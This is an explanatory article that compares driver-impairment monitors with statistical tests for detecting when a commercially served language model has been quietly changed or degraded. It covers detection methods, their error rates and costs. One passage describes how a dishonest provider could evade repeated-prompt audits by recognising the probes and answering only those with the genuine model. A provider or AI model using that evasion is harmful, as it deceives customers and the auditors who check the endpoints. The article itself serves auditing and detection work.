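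Low doses of alcohol and a night without sleep made pursuit fall behind the target by similar amounts. Catch-up saccades made up for nearly all of this lag after alcohol, but at best only part of it after a sleepless night. Suppose a target moves at 20 degrees per second and the eyes follow at 18, falling 2 degrees further behind every second. The drinker's extra saccades recover almost all of that distance, while the tired person's leave a gap. Tyson and colleagues infer that alcohol at these doses mainly disturbs the cortex, which processes visual motion, whereas sleep loss also affects the midbrain and brainstem, which control saccades. Only one person was in both the alcohol and sleep groups, so differences between the people may explain some of the contrast.

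A test of pursuit would therefore catch both low-dose alcohol and a sleepless night, which supports the idea of a shared pathway. But pursuit was nearly normal after a week of short sleep or a sleepless night with caffeine, so a monitor that measured only pursuit would probably miss people in either condition. They still made more catch-up saccades than usual, so a monitor that counted saccades might flag them, though the flag would indicate a change that isn't necessarily degradation.

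Roadside sobriety tests are a clearer case of a probe that responds to one cause of impairment, alcohol, and not another, sleep loss. In *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication on Field Sobriety Testing*, Citek, Elmont and colleagues examined 29 people twice, once after a normal night and once after about 30 hours awake. Most participants drank to reach a target blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% to 0.11%, and a few drank just enough to smell of alcohol. Police officers specially trained to recognize impaired drivers ran the tests without knowing who had slept or what anyone's alcohol level was.

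The officers watched each person's eyes follow an object to the side, then had the person walk heel to toe and stand on one leg. They counted standard signs of impairment, such as jerking of the eyes. People with an alcohol level of 0.08% or above averaged four or more of the six eye signs, and people below that level averaged fewer. Sleep loss did not significantly change the number of signs, before or after drinking. With 29 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect of sleep loss, but probably not one as large as alcohol's.

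Citek and colleagues examined whether drunk drivers could plausibly blame their test results on tiredness, and found that they mostly could not. The same result is a problem for detecting impairment from any cause. Sleep deprivation greatly increases the risk of a crash, yet sober people who had been awake for 30 hours looked no different from rested people on these tests. This may be partly because the officers could not measure finely enough. One of the signs they looked for was a lack of smooth pursuit, which NASA's eye tracker did detect after a sleepless night.

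### Trying a detector on the wrong impairment

If different impairments look alike, a detector for one should also respond to another. DrIIVE, a research program of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), came close to testing this. *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (Brown, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes separate detectors for alcohol, drowsiness and distraction, work that NHTSA first published in 2022. The detectors used recordings from a simulator, where people drove for about 45 minutes on a city street, an interstate and then a dark rural road.

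The detectors used no probe and relied mainly on steering, pedals and lane position. Each used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a stretch of driving looks impaired. A second program smoothed the votes over time, because a driver who was drowsy a minute ago is probably still drowsy.

The researchers also tried giving each driver a personal baseline by measuring each signal in standard deviations from that driver's unimpaired average. This made a large difference to two of the detectors.

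| Detector | Area under ROC curve, no personal baseline | With personal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Drowsiness | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Distraction | 0.82 | no improvement |

Without a baseline of each driver's own driving, the alcohol detector did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that personal baselines help, but even with them the detector wrongly flagged about 41% of the driving by people who were not over the alcohol threshold. The researchers also knew which drives were sober, information an ordinary car would not have.

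DrIIVE then ran each detector on recordings of the other impairments. The drowsiness detector's random forest flagged about 62% of the distraction recordings. It flagged between 66% and 79% of the alcohol recordings, depending on whether it also had data on the driver's head position. DrIIVE counted these as errors because it aimed to tell the impairments apart, but they would be successes for a monitor meant to detect impairment from any cause.

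However, these results don't show that the drowsiness detector responds to alcohol. The alcohol experiment included sober drives, and it took place late at night, when some people were probably drowsy as well. A high overall rate could mean that the detector flags nearly everyone, so the researchers would have to compare how often it flags the same people when drunk and when sober.

The alcohol detector's results are also hard to interpret. Its random forest flagged 9% of the drowsiness recordings before the smoothing step and 89% after it. A version with head-position data flagged almost none of them, and no version flagged any of the distraction recordings. Without personal baselines, however, the detector also missed at least 97% of the drunk driving. If the researchers used that version for the cross-tests, the low rates would reflect how rarely it flagged anything, rather than an ability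 to tell alcohol from other causes.

The program's summary volume, also by Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), calls the cross-test results mixed, which seems fair. The main report adds that the effects of alcohol and drowsiness are similar enough that a unique signature for each is hard to find. Together with NASA's results, this suggests that the effects overlap in coarse measures such as lane position but differ in fine measurements of the eyes.

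A single test suits distraction least, because distraction comes and goes quickly. DrIIVE's distraction detector worked on one-second stretches of driving, while its drowsiness detector used one minute and its alcohol detector used five. A driver could look down at a phone for three seconds between two 30-second light trains, and the monitor would miss it. The right response also differs, since a distracted driver needs an immediate warning to look up and a drunk driver needs to stop driving.

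### Toyota's ten-second tests

A short test before the drive avoids some of these difficulties, and Toyota's research institute has tried four such tests. In *Beyond Breathalyzers*, Stent, Gideon and colleagues asked people in a driving simulator to follow a moving dot, to hold their gaze on a fixed point while turning their head, to read short messages, and to respond to two traffic-light signals by pressing or releasing buttons on the steering wheel. They designed the tests for the kind of camera that many new cars already have.

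All 50 participants took the tests sober. Twenty then drank until their blood alcohol concentration averaged 0.096%, the other 30 stayed sober, and everyone took the tests again. The sober group strengthens the design because it shows how much people's responses change through practice or a long day in the laboratory. For each person, a program trained on other participants compared 8.5 seconds of the first session with 8.5 seconds of the second to predict whether the person had been drinking.

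They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of drunk sessions and the share of sober sessions that the program classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. The traffic-light test reached 0.67, and the other three were at or slightly above chance. That 0.67 was the best of 20 combinations of test and training data, so a repeat with new people might score somewhat lower. For comparison, Stent and colleagues cite 0.65 for the one-leg stand, 0.68 for the heel-to-toe walk and 0.77 for the police eye test.

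By the same measure, ADAM CogTec's results for alcohol on its first camera system come to 0.89, at about half the alcohol level. Part of the gap may be due to observation time. Salti and colleagues observed each person for many hours, whereas the Toyota program used only a few seconds of observation, and its results improved with more. But the Toyota experiment had a sober control group, and its code and data are public, so it is the better guide to what a quick test can do now. ADAM CogTec's figures need independent replication.

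Stent and colleagues tested only alcohol, so their experiment doesn't directly show whether the tests can detect impairment from other causes. It does show that the choice of probe matters a great deal. They picked all four tests because earlier research had linked alcohol to the abilities involved, yet three barely worked. In the gaze tests, head movements often made the tracker lose the eyes. Adding pupil size to the traffic-light test did not help. A developer who wants one probe for every cause needs it to work even for causes nobody has studied yet.

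### Why most alarms would be wrong

A monitor that did match ADAM CogTec's figures would still raise mostly false alarms, because most drivers are not impaired. Suppose 1 driver in 100 is impaired, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 83% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 drivers, 100 are impaired, and the monitor flags 83 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 others, which is 495 people. Only 83 of the 578 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. In general,

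$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ is the false alarm rate and $p$ is the share of drivers who are impaired.

The false alarm rate matters much more here than the sensitivity. ADAM CogTec's second camera system was slightly more sensitive to alcohol, at 85%, but its false alarm rate was 20%, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

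The real share of impaired drivers may be far below 1 in 100. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year in the United States, or about 1 impaired trip in 1,800. At that rate, a monitor with 83% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate would be correct in fewer than 1 of every 100 alarms, and it would raise about 11 billion false alarms a year if it ran on every trip.

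NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Its own figure of 227 billion trips suggests more, since 0.1% of that is 227 million. If a test caught 99.9% of impaired drivers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unimpaired ones, only about 36% of its alarms would be correct. NHTSA knows of no technology that claims to come anywhere close to 99.9% accuracy.

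A monitor that catches drowsy and drugged drivers as well as drunk ones has more impaired drivers to find, so a larger share of its alarms will be correct. The 1 in 100 rate in the example is about 18 times the rate implied by the alcohol figures, but some groups of drivers may well reach or exceed it. If 1 in 10 drivers on a company's night shift were impaired, about 65% of alarms would be correct.

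The response to an alarm matters just as much. Salti and colleagues suggest alerting the driver or notifying a fleet dispatcher, who could call to check on the driver. A false alarm would then waste a few minutes. Preventing the car from starting can strand a sober person, and NHTSA points out that stopping a car in its lane could also be dangerous.

### The US rule on impaired-driving technology

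Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became US law on November 15, 2021, required the government to issue a rule within three years that would put this kind of technology in every new passenger car. A car could comply by monitoring how the person drives and identifying whether they may be impaired, by detecting a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or by doing both. In each case, the car must also be able to prevent or limit driving. The monitoring option does not specify a cause of impairment, so a monitor that detects impairment from any cause could in principle satisfy it.

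The system also has to be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action by the people in the car. That seems to rule out Toyota's traffic-light test, the only one of the four that worked, because the driver has to press buttons. Lights at the edge of vision might qualify, since the driver's eyes respond to them automatically.

NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. The deadline of November 15, 2024 passed without a rule, as Dingell and Lujan (2025) complained in a letter to the agency. The law allows an extension of up to three years. In its February 2026 report, NHTSA said it remained committed to issuing a rule but gave no date. It had still not formally proposed one by October 24, 2026, according to Fix (2026) in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the requirement.

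Congress has left the requirement in place so far. The House rejected an attempt to block its funding in January 2026, according to the Dallas Express. McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* that in July, Representative Scott Perry was promoting a bill to repeal the requirement. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and object to its cost and effect on privacy.

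NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that it has found no commercially available product that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It also lacks a way to test one. By law, a safety standard needs an objective test, so that manufacturers can know in advance whether a car will pass. To test breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype that imitates the breath of someone who has been drinking. The tools and procedures for testing cameras that infer impairment from a driver's eyes or behavior do not exist yet. Testing a monitor that uses personal baselines would presumably require simulating the same driver both sober and impaired. A monitor meant to detect impairment from any cause would be even harder to certify, because someone would have to decide which causes the test should include.

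## Detecting that an AI model has changed

Driver monitors are hard to certify partly because nobody can produce the same driver sober and impaired on demand. This is easy with AI models, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), copy it and damage the copy by a known amount. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange from 58 altered copies of each model. The damage increases in steps, for example from one extra training update to 512, so the benchmark shows how small a change a detector can catch.

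Detectors differ mainly in the information they need. Some providers reveal token probabilities, but most return only text. For open-weight models, the tester can also run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the provider's.

### Testing whether two samples match

All the detectors test the same null hypothesis, which is that the present outputs and the baseline outputs come from the same distribution. If $P$ gives the baseline model's probabilities and $Q$ the present model's, the hypothesis is

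$$H_0: \; Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

The tester measures the distance between two samples of outputs and computes a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a preset level, commonly 0.05, the tester rejects the hypothesis and concludes that something has changed. The preset level is the false alarm rate of a single test. The test's power, or sensitivity, is the probability that it detects a real change.

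Most of these methods get the p-value from a permutation test, which assumes little about how outputs vary. Suppose three readings of a token's log probability last week were −0.30, −0.31 and −0.32, and three readings today are −0.34, −0.35 and −0.36. The averages differ by 0.04. If nothing has changed, the labels "last week" and "today" are arbitrary, so the tester can shuffle them. There are 20 ways to split six readings into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped put the averages 0.04 apart. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is too high to reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed, even though the two groups don't overlap. With ten readings on each side there are 184,756 splits, and groups that don't overlap would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

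The null hypothesis is that the model behaves the same as the baseline on every prompt, but a tester can try only a few. One clear difference refutes the hypothesis. If the test finds no difference, the model may still have changed in a way that other probes, or more of them, would reveal.

### With token probabilities

Log Probability Tracking, the method that sends the single letter "x", compares ten replies from each of two periods. Each reply lists up to 20 of the most likely tokens with their log probabilities. If a token is missing from a list, the method uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher. A permutation test on the distance between the two periods gives the p-value.

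One token of output is enough because most modifications, including fine-tuning (further training on new examples), change weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities on almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the area under the ROC curve by only about 0.01 over the shortest.

They also ran two text-based methods on TinyChange. One was Model Equality Testing, explained in the next part. The other uses 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to check for changes in how often the model gets each question right.

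| Method | ROC area | Cost of testing hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of Log Probability Tracking is its lower price. It is also better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of 1 weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed about 1 in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. It could even detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one update to the weights based on one example. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step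 did.

The team also queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The team asked four providers about earlier alarms. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Many of the alarms are therefore probably correct, but the method's false alarm rate on real endpoints is unknown.

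The method works only as long as providers allow its probes. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token probes there. It did not impose this minimum on its own API.

### With text alone

Without log probabilities, the tester has to estimate the distribution by collecting answers. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so two sets of answers from an unchanged model may have none in common. The test therefore needs a measure of partial similarity.

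Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers have the same token, a measure based on the Hamming distance. They then compare the similarity within each sample with the similarity between samples, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are baseline answers and $z$ and $z'$ are current answers to the same prompt, and $k$ is the number of positions at which two answers match. Suppose any two answers from an unchanged model match at 20 of 50 positions on average. The MMD is then 20 + 20 − 40, or zero. If a change reduces the matches between baseline and current answers to 12, while answers within each sample still match at 20, the MMD rises to 16. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a value that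 high.

Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages, each for up to 50 tokens. They tested copies with a hidden watermark in the choice of words, and quantized copies, which store weights at lower precision to save money. With ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower for the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Many of the changes in TinyChange are smaller than most of those Gao and colleagues tested, which probably explains why Model Equality Testing does so poorly on TinyChange.

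They also fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, and the Wikipedia prompts still revealed the change. A tester may therefore not need to guess what the provider altered in order to detect a change. Toyota's driver tests, by contrast, depended heavily on the choice of probe.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. They flagged 11, and the tests cost less than $1 per endpoint. Some of these endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have.

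Another way to measure similarity is to compare features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) did this in *You've Changed* and could tell older OpenAI models apart. However, they generated 2,000 fictional reviews per model, as well as news stories and tweets, which is a lot of text for a routine check.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that tests endpoints continuously. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and computes the energy distance for each prompt:

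$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

$X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of baseline answers, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are embeddings of new ones. As with MMD, the result is zero if baseline answers differ from new ones no more than answers within each group differ from one another. The system adds up the distances over all prompts, runs a permutation test and accumulates the evidence from successive rounds.

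Leshin and colleagues tested Stability Monitor on models they hosted themselves, running it hourly and changing one thing at a time. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the monitor raised an alarm for an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers. In November, an endpoint run by another company, DeepInfra, had set off an alarm at nearly every check. An endpoint that varies that much has no stable baseline for detecting a change.

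A dishonest provider could evade tests that keep sending the same prompts by recognizing those prompts and answering them with the real model, while giving customers a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to spot. It draws 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and sends each one to the provider only once. An authentic copy of the model on the tester's own computer answers each prompt 100 times.

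The local copy then scores every answer by how far down its list of likely tokens each token was, on a logarithmic scale. For each prompt, the tester ranks the provider's answer among the 100 local ones. If the provider is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. About 10 should fall in the most unexpected tenth, and 40 would be strong evidence of a different model. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard check for departures from an expected distribution, turns the unevenness into a p-value.

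Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced anywhere from none to all of their answers with those of a quantized copy, and averaged each test's power over that range. For three models quantized to 4 bits, the rank test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it averaged 0.05, no higher than its false alarm rate. The rank test works only for open-weight models, and they did not test it against a provider that knows the method. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such comparisons of whole distributions with checks in which the provider and the reference use the same random seed, which removes sampling randomness from the comparison.

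### Border inputs

The text-based tests above need hundreds of answers or a local copy of the model, which makes hourly monitoring of many endpoints expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces a cheaper method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses better probes called border inputs. A border input is a prompt on which two or more tokens tie for most likely first token.

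A vocabulary of two tokens shows why ties are so useful. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two logits. At temperature $T$, the probability of the leading token is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

A small modification to the model changes $\Delta$ slightly. The signal is how far $p$ moves for each unit of change in $\Delta$, which is $p(1-p)/T$. The noise is the variance of a single draw, $p(1-p)$. Dividing the square of the signal by the noise gives the sensitivity of the probe:

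$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\left[p(1-p)/T\right]^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

If the tokens tie, $p$ is one half at every temperature, so the ratio is $1/(4T^2)$ and grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If they don't tie, $p$ approaches 1 exponentially fast, so the numerator shrinks much faster than $T^2$ and the ratio approaches zero.

| Temperature | Sensitivity with a tie | Sensitivity with a gap of 1 |
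|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

If a modification pushes two tied logits apart by 0.05, the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of draws to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of draws are enough. If the logits were already 1 apart, the same modification would have no visible effect at 0.01, because the leading token is sampled essentially every time before and after.

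Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for a full vocabulary and almost any small change to the weights. The exceptions are changes that shift all the tied logits equally and so leave the tie intact.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, although in theory ties between real numbers should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to run-to-run variation in how servers process requests. B3IT therefore depends partly on the same variation that makes other tests less precise.

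To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts, each three times at the lowest available temperature, and keeps any prompt that produces more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws produce both 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two draws. A fourth draw would be worth the extra request only if more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs. On most of the commercial endpoints the team tried, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record the baseline.

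### Errors in a two-token example

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are equally likely in the baseline for one border input. B3IT's basic test, the support-mismatch test, flags any difference between the set of tokens in the baseline sample and the set in a new sample.

With three new draws, an unchanged model gives three identical answers with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. One of the tokens is then missing, and the test raises a false alarm. If a modification has broken the tie so that the model always answers "Yes", the test detects the change unless all 50 baseline draws were also "Yes", which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵. Sensitivity is therefore almost perfect, but false alarms are far too frequent. Ten new draws would reduce the false alarm rate to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

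For a tie among $k$ tokens, the probability that a sample of $n$ draws misses at least one of them is at most

$$m(n) = k\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n}$$

A false alarm requires a miss in either the baseline sample or the new one, so its probability is at most the sum of $m$ for the two samples. When more tokens are tied, keeping this bound low requires more draws. With three tied tokens and ten new draws, the bound is about 5%. For the two-token case, Chauvin and colleagues prove that no test based on the same draws can improve on the support-mismatch test by more than a constant factor.

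In their experiments, they reduced false alarms by using five border inputs with three draws each. They also replaced the comparison of sets with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. Against a baseline of exactly 50–50, three identical draws give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The test averages the distance over the five inputs.

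If the threshold is 0.5, an unchanged model sets off an alarm only when all five inputs give identical draws by chance, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. A model in which all five ties have broken will always set it off. If a modification breaks only four of the ties, a tester must lower the threshold to 0.4 to be sure of catching it, which raises the false alarm rate to about 1.6%.

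In practice, five prompts with ten draws each also worked better than one prompt with 50 draws, presumably because a small modification can leave any particular tie almost intact.

### How well B3IT works

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. B3IT reached a ROC area of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year, with hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best text-based method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's area for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Log Probability Tracking is cheaper where a provider reveals log probabilities, but B3IT comes close to its accuracy using only text.

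They also searched 93 commercial endpoints for border inputs and monitored the 53 that had at least one, sampling each input three times a day for 23 days. To exclude temporary fluctuations, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for an equal period. Eight endpoints met this condition.

One of the eight changes matches an entry in a public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes affected a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced on January 23, but they occurred at other providers, so any connection to that replacement is speculative. The other five have no outside confirmation.

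B3IT detected eight changes in 23 days across 53 endpoints, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Log Probability Tracking found 0.86 per endpoint per year on its own set of endpoints. B3IT may have caught more real changes or raised more false alarms, or the endpoints it monitored may have been less stable. The published data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The controlled tests also used only small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The theory does not depend on model size, but nobody has measured B3IT's error rates on known changes to a much larger model.

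Some endpoints also offer no usable border inputs. In a broader search of 131 endpoints, the team found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning tokens. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the tester could not see the first token the model produced. Results can also differ between providers of the same model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team found dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own endpoint and none on Amazon's after about 15,000 requests. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than 1, so the method cannot use the low temperatures that make it sensitive.

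After every detected change, the tester has to search for new border inputs, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. Stability Monitor avoids this search by using the same prompts for every endpoint, but it needs 800 requests per check instead of 15. B3IT also cannot show whether the baseline was right to begin with, because it detects departures from a baseline without establishing which model produced it (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026).

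### Multiple-choice probes for current models

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that works without low temperatures, log probabilities or a local copy of the model. It was designed to check relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. The model is prompted to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models consistently favor certain options even when told to choose at random, and the favored options differ between models.

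The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each of five such probes from a trusted endpoint, and later compares them with 50 answers per probe from the relay. Suppose the trusted model picks "7" in 600 of 1,000 answers and the relay picks it in 20 of 50. Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard comparison of observed and expected counts, gives a p-value of about 0.005. If the other four probes each give 0.5, the average p-value is 0.4, and the evidence disappears. Miao and colleagues instead combine the five values with

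$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

Very small p-values dominate this sum. In the example, the combined p-value is about 0.025, low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

The team tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they examined most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, replacing a model with a different one is a large change. The main experiments did not include slightly damaged copies like those in TinyChange, so the method's sensitivity to subtle degradation remains unknown.

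### Why an alarm does not mean the model is worse

Rejecting the null hypothesis does not show whether a model performs worse or why its outputs differ. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, Model Equality Testing flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. Miao and colleagues found that small configuration changes can also set off an alarm for some models, even when the model itself has not changed.

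However, each test can miss changes that another detects, depending on the cause. *AgentProv* (2026), a method that checks which software tool a model chooses, was run alongside Model Equality Testing and the rank test on nine OpenRouter endpoints. It found no significant difference from the reference on seven endpoints, compared with two for the rank test and one for Model Equality Testing. On a Llama endpoint, only the rank test detected a difference, possibly because of numerical precision. On a Gemma endpoint, only Model Equality Testing did, probably because the wording had shifted without affecting the choice of tool. A tester who wants to cover many causes should therefore run more than one test.

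A larger distance does not necessarily mean a worse model either. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven commercial routes to DeepSeek models departed from a trusted reference. The average departure had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but routes with occasional extreme departures tended to do worse on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks. Seven routes are too few to establish a general pattern, but the Terminal-Bench result makes sense because a single bad stretch can ruin a long task.

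A tester can use the same statistics to detect a change in performance. In the framework of Gao and colleagues, the tester replaces the count of matching tokens with a score for whether each answer is correct, so that the test rejects the null hypothesis only if accuracy differs. The test then ignores harmless changes such as a missing space, but it has less power to detect small differences because it discards most of the information in the text.

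## Telling a worse model from a merely different one

Marking answers right or wrong brings a test closer to measuring degradation, but a score can fall sharply even if the model has lost no ability. In the best-known case, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, put the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4. They reported that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%.

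### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Those figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version, from July 2023, showed a far bigger drop. GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money, and the study seemed to confirm it.

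Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They asked the same snapshots about 500 composites, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March snapshot called almost every number prime, while the June snapshot called almost every number composite. Neither usually worked out the answer. In one response, the March snapshot listed the possible divisors of 19,997, then called it prime without trying any of them. GPT-4's default answer had changed, but on this evidence it had never been able to do the task.

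In August, Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composites to their test, which gave the scores of 84% for March and 51% for June. The June score is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The March score is higher but may not reflect real ability. They chose the new composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that used the last digit to rule out those numbers and called every other number prime would score about 84%. The revised March score is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, though the match doesn't prove that the March snapshot worked this way.

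The scoring of computer code caused a similar problem. The first version of the study counted a response as a success only if it ran exactly as written, and GPT-4's success rate fell from just over half in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the response from running as a program. When the researchers removed the extra text and checked whether the code solved the problem, the success rate instead rose from 52% to 70%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) also shows how much scoring can affect results. Changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%.

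Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model may have a capability that a particular prompt doesn't elicit. Developers give a model its capabilities mainly in its first round of training, which takes months. They then adjust its behavior with fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which they repeat often. A fall in a score after an update is therefore more likely to reflect changed behavior than lost capability.

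In another task in the revised study, the researchers asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. When the prompt told the model to think step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June snapshot was no worse at answering directly, but it no longer followed the instruction to write out its working, and its average response shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability.

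That is little help to a customer whose software has stopped working, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. A tester can cover both concerns by scoring each answer twice, once exactly as the customer's software would read it and once allowing for differences in format. If only the strict score falls, the problem is the format. If both fall, the tester can try other prompts before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

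### Counting only the answers that changed

The drop on the prime numbers was far too large to be chance. An ordinary change to a serving stack may lower accuracy by only a percentage point or less, and the tester then has to decide whether the drop is real. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The old and new models answer the same $N$ items, and the tester sorts the items into four groups.

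| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | $d$ | $c$ |
| New model wrong | $b$ | $a$ |

The old model's accuracy is $(b+d)/N$ and the new model's is $(c+d)/N$. Subtracting one from the other removes $d$:

$$\delta = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

The loss of accuracy, $\delta$, therefore depends only on the flips, the items that went from right to wrong ($b$) or from wrong to right ($c$). If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses:

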